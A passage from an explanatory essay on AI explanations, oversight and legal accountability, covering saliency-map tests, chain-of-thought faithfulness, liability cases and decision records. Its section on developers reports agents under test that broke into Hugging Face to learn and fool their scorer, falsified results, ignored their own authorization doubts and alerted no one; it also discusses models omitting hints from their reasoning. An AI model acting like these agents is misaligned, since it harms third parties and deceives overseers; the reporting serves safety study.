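Shapley's rule splits these 20 points equally between the signs, but the display doesn't show the split. A different model, with risks of 10%, 40%, 30% and 60% for the same four cases, would produce the same display even though its two signs don't interact.

The explanation could mislead the nurse if the blood pressure cuff had slipped and the man's pressure was really normal. She might subtract the displayed 20 points from 60 and conclude that his risk was 40%. That would be right for the model without the interaction, but under the model in the table his risk is 30%. If the hospital's rule is to call the doctor at 35%, she would call even though the corrected prediction is below the threshold.

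A counterfactual would be more useful to her here, such as "With normal blood pressure, the risk would be 30%." But the effects of separate counterfactual changes don't add up to the total rise in risk. Removing the high lactate lowers the risk by 40 points and removing the low blood pressure lowers it by 30. Those reductions total 70 points, though the risk rose by only 50, because either change also removes the effect of the combination.

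Exact Shapley scores are harder to compute for real systems, because the number of combinations doubles with every input. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million. SHAP, a popular method, approximates the scores instead, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) note in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Developers also have to decide what counts as the absence of a sign. They could compare the man's pulse with a healthy pulse or with the average pulse on the ward, and the scores would differ.

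### Heat maps that ignore the model

Shapley scores at least depend on the model, while some heat maps barely do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using image-recognition networks. Layer by layer, they replaced the weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, with random numbers and redrew the heat map each time. A map that shows what the network learned should change as that learning disappears.

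| Method | Heat map once the weights were random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed substantially |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Still showed the shape of the object, though positive and negative scores no longer matched the original |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Did not change |

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat", and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures. Yet some of their heat maps still highlighted sensible parts of the image, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate ones. They point out that if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to scans at random, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

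Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. This resemblance helps explain the maps' appeal.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the randomization test depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the right label. Failing the 2018 test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Researchers still use the test, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a new kind of image model, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. The map could still highlight the wrong things.

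### Whether people find a planted fault

Usually nobody knows what the correct heat map would look like. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model, so that they know what a faithful explanation should show.

In 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the scenery. The heat maps highlighted the background, but they were much less useful for detecting labeling errors. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much the same as they did with the correct labels.

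The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognizes dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps for the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, and testers mostly rejected it because its answers were visibly wrong.

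Adebayo and colleagues concede that this may be because people can judge a dog's breed for themselves. The nurse is working with a forecast, so she can't rely on seeing the mistake herself.

The fault in these experiments was fairly easy to spot. Real faults can be obscure. One hip-fracture model, for example, relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could find a fault that nobody had warned them about. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told only some of them what kind of fault to look for. The table gives the median rating on the same five-point scale.

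| What people saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had a warning. (A concept score measures how much an output depends on something a person has named, such as the hospital tag.) The figures are slightly more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only the answers rated both the same. A tester who lowers a rating from 4 to 3 might ask for more tests. But that tester has not rejected the model,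 and a company in a hurry to sell it could easily ignore the lower rating.

Heat maps also highlighted the hospital tag in models that didn't rely on it. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, ten rely on the tag, and heat maps highlight it in nine of those ten and in 45 of the other 90. Engineers would have to investigate 54 models to find the nine that rely on it. If they removed the tags and retrained one of the other 45, they wouldn't fix the real problem and might stop looking for it.

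*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a common measure for all kinds of explanation. But a person still has to notice what the explanation reveals, and the 2022 ratings suggest that many people won't. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) is of more practical use to developers. It tests explanation methods for faithfulness on a model with a planted fault, then uses the results to choose a method for finding the fault. This is a better basis for choosing than how convincing the maps look.

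### Whether a chain of thought is faithful

A language model's answer may depend partly on things its chain of thought leaves out, so developers can't assume the text is a full record of how the model reached the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning. The researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same after a mistake was inserted, it probably didn't depend on that step. Answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. The study predates the training of models to reason at length, so the result may not apply to today's models.

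Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested newer models by asking them questions first without a hint and then with one. For a medical exam question, the hint might be "A senior doctor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The models often used hints without mentioning them.

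The percentage from such a test has to be interpreted carefully. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 240 of them, and mentions the hint in its chain of thought in 60 of those cases, or 25% (these figures are invented). Models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the switches might have happened without a hint. If 40 would have, the hint caused only about 200, and the rate is nearer 30%. The result also covers only hints, which researchers use because they know what changed, so it doesn't show how often a model leaves out an ordinary reason, such as a patient's age.

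More recent work suggests that training models to reason has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the study used only one kind of hint, which played on models' tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then says yes when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful, but not entirely.

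Operators may not see a model's chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the chain of thought in openly available models diverges from the answer that follows it. A doctor who reads only the answer could miss a reason that the model gave in its chain of thought.

Even a chain of thought with no false statements can mislead by omission. If the ward's system used pulse, breathing and the number of notes, but the text discussed only pulse and breathing, every sentence could be accurate and the nurse would still miss the fault. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that monitorability varies sharply between families of models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model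 the company has broadly released, is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who accepted chains of thought as explanations would therefore have to ask for new tests of each new model.

### What an operator can put right during a shift

A nurse on a night shift can correct a bad input, or disregard the output if the patient is unlike those the model was trained on, but she can't retrain the model.

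Bad inputs, like the swapped digits in the man's temperature, are the easier problem if the screen shows the readings. The alert's explanation can also help her decide which readings to check. In the lactate example, correcting a false lactate result would lower the risk by 40 points, and correcting a false blood pressure would lower it by 30. She might still start with the blood pressure, because she can repeat it in a minute and a lactate test needs another blood sample. The software can then run the model again with the new reading, which is more reliable than adjusting the old scores by hand.

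But attribution scores can direct the nurse away from the worst errors. Suppose the man's blood pressure is low, but a faulty cuff reports it as normal. With high lactate as the only warning sign in its data, the model estimates his risk at 30% instead of 60%. The screen would show "lactate 20, blood pressure 0". Those scores accurately describe the calculation, but a nurse who used them to decide what to check would repeat the lactate test, find nothing wrong, and leave the cuff alone. She needs a rule for checking the readings themselves, such as repeating any that don't fit how the patient looks.

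It is harder to tell from a heat map that a patient is unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things, including handwritten digits and a mixture of birds and dogs. Some of the heat maps looked much like those from a network trained to recognize clothes. The networks usually ranked the pixels in quite a different order, but nobody can see that by looking at a heat map. A heat map may therefore look normal even when the network has learned nothing relevant to the image.

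A plain warning would help the nurse more than an explanation of the output. If the hospital moved a 16-year-old to the ward, the screen could show "This system has no training data on patients under 18," which would give her a good reason to rely on her own examination.

### What developers can repair later

Developers can compare thousands of cases, run experiments and change the system. Caruana's team could correct the asthma pattern in its pneumonia model by changing one number, but developers can rarely correct a neural network that way.

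Some models are designed in a way that makes them easier to repair. A concept bottleneck model estimates a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a procedure in which a person marks the concepts that shouldn't matter, so that developers can remove them and retrain the model. Computer science students did the marking in six trial sessions. Students can tell that the background shouldn't decide a bird's species. It is much harder to judge whether the number of nurses' notes should affect the estimate of a patient's risk, because the notes may reflect real worry about the patient, and that judgment needs someone who knows the ward.

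AI agents are harder to debug because the fault may lie in days of activity rather than a single output. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' chains of thought and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

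The agents' reasoning text suggested that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and then fool it. From their actions alone, the break-in might have looked like an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60.

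The text also showed that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, even though they had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating. The agents' belief would have been very hard to infer from their actions.

Developers could act on these findings by removing impossible tasks, which were one cause of the cheating. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Clearer instructions would probably achieve less, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."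 METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did so.

The investigation left other questions open, some because of flaws in the records that would matter to a court as well as to an engineer. Agents had falsified results in around 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

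The researchers had about $400,000 worth of computing credits but only six days at OpenAI, which was too little time for people to read so much text. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. METR didn't have time to carefully check the labels for the 100 agents' motives, so the figures are rough.

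Counting the motives in the text shows only what the agents wrote, which may not be a faithful account of why they acted. To test whether interest in the scorer caused the attack, researchers could run the agents again, tell them how the scorer worked, and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The stated motive is still believable because it also fits the agents' messages and actions, including the days they spent on experiments to find out how the scorer worked. METR had argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative even if they aren't fully faithful, and this case supports that view.

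The reasoning text couldn't show how training had produced agents that behaved this way, and OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out of the investigation. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but METR didn't test the idea. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause, though METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

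An operator supervising agents can't wait that long, or read millions of words while the agents work. Software could scan the agents' reasoning for statements that an action is out of scope, and alert the operator in time to stop it. OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought of Astra and similar models during internal use. This protects people only while the models' written reasoning includes such statements.

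### Reading the model's internals

Some researchers examine the numbers inside a network as it runs, rather than rely on explanations in words or pictures. One such method, TCAV, produced the concept scores in the 2022 experiment. A developer collects examples that contain a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and others that don't. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. It then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a particular answer. If the tag doesn't affect the answer, a step towards "tag" should raise the score about as often as a step in a random direction.

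Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could detect a model's reliance on tags and stripes and was less prone to false alarms than heat maps. But it did poorly on the blurred background, even when they tested for blur directly. It also can't find a concept that nobody has thought to name, so a developer who suspects that the ward's system relies on the number of notes could use it to check, but a nurse who doesn't suspect this would learn nothing from it.

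A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a network's internal numbers, such as whether the answer it is about to give is right. Researchers have tried this on reasoning models. A probe could warn operators that an output may be wrong. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a probe flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones (again, the figures are invented). About 47% of the flagged predictions would be wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. As with a confidence score, the nurse could use the probe to decide which outputs to check first but not to learn why they were doubtful, and the supplier would have to prove its accuracy on real patients.

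Probes can also mislead developers. A network's internal numbers may contain a patient's sex, for example, without the prediction depending on it. To show that the prediction does depend on sex, developers have to change those numbers and see whether the prediction changes, much as Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning text. That requires access to the numbers, which a hospital that uses the system through a supplier's website doesn't have.

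OpenAI's overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and methods that examine a model's internals are an obvious candidate. For now, these are mostly tools for developers and auditors who have a specific suspicion to test. A supplier who offers one to operators as an explanation should have to show that it helps them find faults they weren't already looking for, which participants in the 2022 experiment struggled with most.

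## Whether explanations make the right people accountable

Suppose the nurse on the ward dismisses the alert because she puts the man's fast pulse down to pain. By morning he is in intensive care with an infection. Accountability now means several things. The man's family want someone to explain why nobody called a doctor. Their lawyer wants to know who is to blame and who should pay. Future patients need somebody to change the alert, the training or the staffing so that the same mistake doesn't happen again.

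An explanation on the nurse's screen could help her give reasons by letting her say what it listed and why she attributed that to pain. A court could also use it as evidence of what she knew, which might help or hurt her case. It would do little to prevent a repeat unless somebody stored it and compared it with other explanations.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose a caseworker stops a family's benefits because an opaque system wrongly scored their claim as suspicious. *The Automated State* (2024) describes critics' fear that government agencies will use such systems to restrict people's rights and then fail to meet even basic demands for reasons.

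Blame is also hard to assign. People usually deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. The caseworker couldn't tell that this score was wrong. The developers didn't write the model's rules by hand, so they may not have foreseen the error either, and a court can't punish a model. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. An explanation might close the gap by giving the caseworker enough information to judge the score, so that she could fairly be held responsible for accepting it.

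One reply is that the people who chose to use the system should answer for that choice, as Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The head of the benefits office knew, or should have known, that caseworkers couldn't check the scores. She can be held responsible for choosing the system anyway, even if nobody explains this family's score.

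This is a good answer to the question of who should pay, but the family still won't know why they lost their benefits, even if the head of the office can say why she bought the system. Blaming her is also harder if the office tested the system carefully and nobody could have predicted the mistake. A law could make the office compensate the family anyway, without finding that anyone had behaved badly.

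Explanations also would not remove other causes of the gap. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many people contribute to a system, software has bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Even if a caseworker understood every score, dozens of people would still have built the software, and its owner might still accept no liability.

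### Flight 447 and the moral crumple zone

Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. She calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" if he takes the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus's speed. The autopilot couldn't work without that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots. The flight computer also switched to a mode that no longer prevented them from stalling the aircraft.

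A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots correct this by lowering the nose. One of the junior pilots instead pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and the aircraft would stall at 10, but the angle reached 23 and later 41. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

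The two sticks moved independently, so neither pilot could feel that one was pushing forward while the other was pulling back. Shortly before the crash, one pilot said, "we don't understand anything". The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

The official investigation blamed a combination of causes, including the crew's actions, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots. Some mentioned only much further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

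Elish thinks the rules encourage blaming the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, even when software does most of the flying. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet long hours of automated flight had left the two junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

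In May 2026, however, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The appeals court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both will appeal.

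So the operator doesn't always keep the blame, but shifting it to the companies took 17 years in this case. It also required evidence, and searchers needed two years to find the flight recorders, which lay about 4,000 metres down.

### Oversight that protects the organisation

Green examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches: restricting decisions that a machine makes alone, stressing that officials may use their own judgement, and requiring human involvement to be meaningful. He then compared what the policies expect of people with research on what people can do.

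Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, people generally can't perform this oversight, and explanations don't make them better at it. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe to use and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. He gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken face-recognition match, where blame shifted to frontline staff and away from those who decided to use the software.

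Later trials have mostly supported Green's claims about explanations. His claim about blame rests more on individual cases, which show that blame can shift to operators but not how often it does.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically. This puts the burden of justification on the people who choose the system, but it depends on the public being able to judge the evidence.

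Governments have been slow to take this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says that keeping a person "in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. But Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. For a bank, that presumably means senior managers answer for a lending system even if a loan officer approves every decision.

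### Looking informed

A displayed explanation could make it seem more reasonable to blame the operator. Elish contrasts Flight 447 with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the machine indicated to technicians that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could learn of the fault only if a patient complained of pain.

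An explanation can take that defence away from an operator. If the nurse saw only a red mark, she could point out that 60 of every 100 alerts are false and that nothing on the screen made this one look different. If the screen also showed "breathing rate 45, pulse 35", the hospital could argue that it had told her why the man was in danger. But the explanation would make her look better informed than she was, because she already knew his pulse and breathing rate and couldn't tell from the scores whether he would get worse.

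Her position is worse if the explanation isn't faithful, because she would have to answer for how she weighed reasons the system didn't actually use. But an explanation could also clear her. If a faulty cuff had led the system to list his blood pressure as harmless, a saved copy of the screen would show that the system had misled her.

### What jurors and the public decide

When mock jurors judge a doctor who used an AI system, they consider more than whether the doctor followed its advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI system recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

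When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not make them judge the doctor more favourably (Medical Xpress, 2021). A doctor who cared only about how jurors would judge them would therefore have little reason to overrule the system. Doctors may fare better in real courts, because one who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care would probably win the case before it reached a jury.

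An AI system's findings can also count against a doctor in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist, a doctor who reads scans. The radiologist's defence was weaker if the AI had spotted a problem that the radiologist had missed. If both had missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient, but a third did when the researchers told them how often the system's "all clear" results were wrong.

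This matters for the choice between explanations and proven reliability, because the error rate helped jurors see that the mistake was understandable even though it did not explain why the system had missed this particular bleed. A hospital that knows its system's error rates can offer the same kind of evidence in defense of its staff.

The order in which the work is done also affects the verdict. Penn State describes a related experiment, published in March 2026, in which a radiologist who used AI reached the wrong conclusion and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

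| How the radiologist worked | Jurors who found a failure in the duty of care |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after the AI's alert | Nearly 75% |
| Read the scan alone, then again after the AI's feedback | 53% |

Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. But it did not help the patient in the story, so a hospital could adopt this routine to protect its doctors in court without knowing whether it prevents mistakes.

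None of these medical experiments tested whether an explanation changes the verdict. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima et al., 2022) predicted that it would, by making a system seem to act for reasons. People might then blame the algorithm and overlook the humans responsible for it.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima et al., 2023) reports an experiment on hiring decisions with about 200 participants. They blamed the AI system, its developer and its user about as much when the system explained itself as when it didn't. But when the explanation showed that the system had discriminated by gender, they blamed the developer more. An explanation can therefore direct blame to the right people if it exposes their mistake, though a supplier who noticed such an explanation would presumably fix the fault or hide it.

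In one experiment, people used an app to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, then read about someone who had been poisoned after the AI made a mistake. They blamed the AI less if it had explained its advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who had followed an AI's advice with people who had followed a human's. Participants held those who followed the AI more responsible, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but punished them no more. A gap that small would probably make little difference in a courtroom.

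Explanations could plausibly make operators look guiltier, but this has not been proven. A direct test would describe the same hospital accident to all mock jurors and vary only whether a nurse had seen the AI system's explanation.

### What a record can answer

After an accident, investigators often need a record of the decision more than the explanation the operator saw. A full record would include the inputs, the model's version, settings and output, what the screen displayed, and what the operator did, with the time of each. The table compares the record and the explanation in the case of the man on the ward.

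| Question after the accident | Explanation on the screen | Decision record | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which readings did the system use? | Lists some of them | Lists all of them | Hospital |
| Which version of the model ran, and what risk triggered an alert? | No answer | Yes | Supplier |
| Why did the system flag him? | Yes, if it is faithful | Only if investigators can run the model again | Supplier |
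| What did the nurse see and do? | Only what it told her, if someone saved it | Yes | Hospital |
| Why did she dismiss the alert? | No answer | Only if she entered a reason | Nurse |
| Why did the hospital choose this system and this many staff? | No answer | No answer | Hospital managers |

Investigators can also use a good record to produce an explanation later. If they suspect that the number of nurses' notes affected the alert, they can run the same model with a different number and see whether the alert disappears. But they can't recover the missing inputs or the model version from an explanation such as "breathing rate 45, pulse 35".

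Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written for the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, point out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank may use one company's software, which sends requests to another company's model over a third company's cloud service. The bank's own logs often include the AI service's inputs and outputs, but often omit the model version, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, and the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result.

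Models also change. Jankov and Piernot note that a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, and without a log of changes it may be impossible to tell which version made a disputed decision. Even a complete log isn't enough if the model is no longer available, as METR found when it couldn't rerun the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. The EU will require hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the man's family might not sue until a year later.

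Records can make the moral crumple zone worse if they cover only the operator. Suppose a log shows that the nurse dismissed the alert at 3.12 am, but not who set the threshold that made 60 of every 100 alerts false alarms. Her part in the accident would be much easier to prove than the hospital's. Investigators also need records of who approved the system, what test results they had seen and how many patients they expected one nurse to watch.

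### A new standard for negligence

Htin (2026), in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in a digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, would use American negligence law to move responsibility away from operators. Someone is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care and causes harm. Courts sometimes decide what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, which finds negligence when

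B < P × L

Here B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital could pay $20,000 a year for a feature that warns nurses when a patient is unlike those in the training data. If the feature would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million injury by 2 percentage points, P × L is $40,000. The hospital would be negligent if it didn't buy it. (These figures are invented.)

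Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is an operator's vigilance. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, doctors can't verify those patterns however hard they try, so B is effectively infinite. Courts then either excuse everyone or decide with hindsight that the operator should have done more. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been streaming a television show, but the car's software had also failed to classify the pedestrian correctly.

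Htin proposes duties that are easier to check. The organisation using the system would have to design the work around what people can do, for example by having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score. It would also have to train staff on how the system works and how it fails. The system would have to show when a case falls outside its training data and which data it is prioritising. Using an opaque model in a high-stakes setting without these aids would be a breach of duty.

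That last rule comes close to an explanation requirement, and it is the weakest part of the proposal. Htin suggests heat maps to show what the model is prioritising, but Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps barely depend on the model. A hospital could use one of those to meet the duty, then argue that its doctor had been properly informed. The warning about unfamiliar cases is easier to defend.

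Htin would reverse the burden of proof for developers. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developers could meet this test through paperwork alone, since a company can follow every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can oversee. But the rule would help with the problem that Jankov and Piernot describe, because it would give the company most likely to hold the missing evidence a strong reason to keep and produce it.

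Developers and the organisations using their systems would also share a duty to monitor them. Users would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once enough reports described the same fault, a developer could no longer call it unforeseeable, and failing to fix it would be negligent. A report from the ward that the system misses patients with few nurses' notes could get it repaired in every hospital that uses it, whether or not a court ever blamed the nurse.

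## How time, stakes and setting change the explanation needed

High stakes are a reason to care about mistakes, but they don't determine what the operator should see or when. A pilot with 40 seconds to avoid another aircraft and a doctor with two weeks to plan cancer treatment both face high stakes, yet a display that suited one would fail the other. Htin would nevertheless require every opaque system in a high-stakes setting to show which data it is prioritising.

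### Five factors

The explanation an operator needs also depends on how long she has to act, how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it, whether she can check the output against an independent source, how skilled she is, and how many such decisions she makes in a shift. The table compares two high-stakes decisions, with invented details.

| | Collision warning in a cockpit | Possible cancer on a scan |
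|---|---|---|
| Time before action | 40 seconds | Several days |
| Cost of an error | Hundreds of deaths, which nobody can undo | Late or needless treatment, which doctors can partly put right |
| Independent source | Other instruments, if there is time | A tissue sample |
| Operator's skill | Long training, but few real warnings | Reads scans every day |
| Decisions per shift | Usually none | 60 |

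Time limits how much anyone can read. The pilot can take in an instruction and perhaps one picture. The radiologist has days for any one patient, but she can't study a page of reasons for each of the 60.

The cost of errors determines how sure an operator has to be before she acts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply a standard rule to security analysts, who either pass an alert on for investigation or close it. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of investigating a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × M, and passing it on has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Passing it on is therefore at least as good when

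p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Higher stakes do not always call for fuller explanations. Suppose that on the invented ward, missing a patient is also ten times as bad as an unnecessary check. An alert there has a 40% chance of being right, so the nurse should act unless something lowers that chance below 9%. Few explanations could do that, and if she would act whatever the explanation showed, reading it only delays her. An explanation matters more when acting wrongly and failing to act are both serious mistakes, as in deciding whether to remove part of a lung. The threshold for acting is then nearer 50%, and modest evidence can change the decision.

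If an action is easy to undo, the operator can act first and look into the reasons later. If she has an independent source, such as a doctor's note about a penicillin allergy, she needs a link to it more than an explanation of the model's reasoning. An explanation can help or harm an expert, because she is better at finding faults in it but loses more if it wrongly persuades her.

### A time budget

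The number of decisions matters because reading explanations takes time away from examining cases. A security analyst who receives 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If each alert comes with an explanation that takes 45 seconds to read, she has 75 seconds left to examine the case and spends three hours of the shift reading explanations. An hour of breaks would cut the 75 seconds to 60.

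Whether reading the explanation is a good use of her time depends on how much examination time it saves. If she needs 90 seconds to examine a case properly, reading the explanation as well brings the total to 135 seconds, and she finishes the shift an hour behind. To keep her on schedule, the explanation has to shorten the examination by 15 seconds, perhaps by pointing her to the right log entry. Otherwise she will probably skip some of the explanations or hurry some of the cases, and compliance with a rule that only requires explanations to be displayed will not show which.

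A shorter display with more detail on request takes less time to read. If a summary takes five seconds, and the operator opens the full explanation for one alert in five, she spends 20 minutes on summaries and 36 on explanations. That leaves 106 seconds for each alert.

The saving is worthwhile only if she opens the right explanations. Suppose the system is wrong about 24 of the 240 alerts, and 18 of those mistakes are among the 48 alerts it is least certain about. The explanations for those 48 alerts would cover 18 mistakes, while 48 explanations chosen at random would cover about five.

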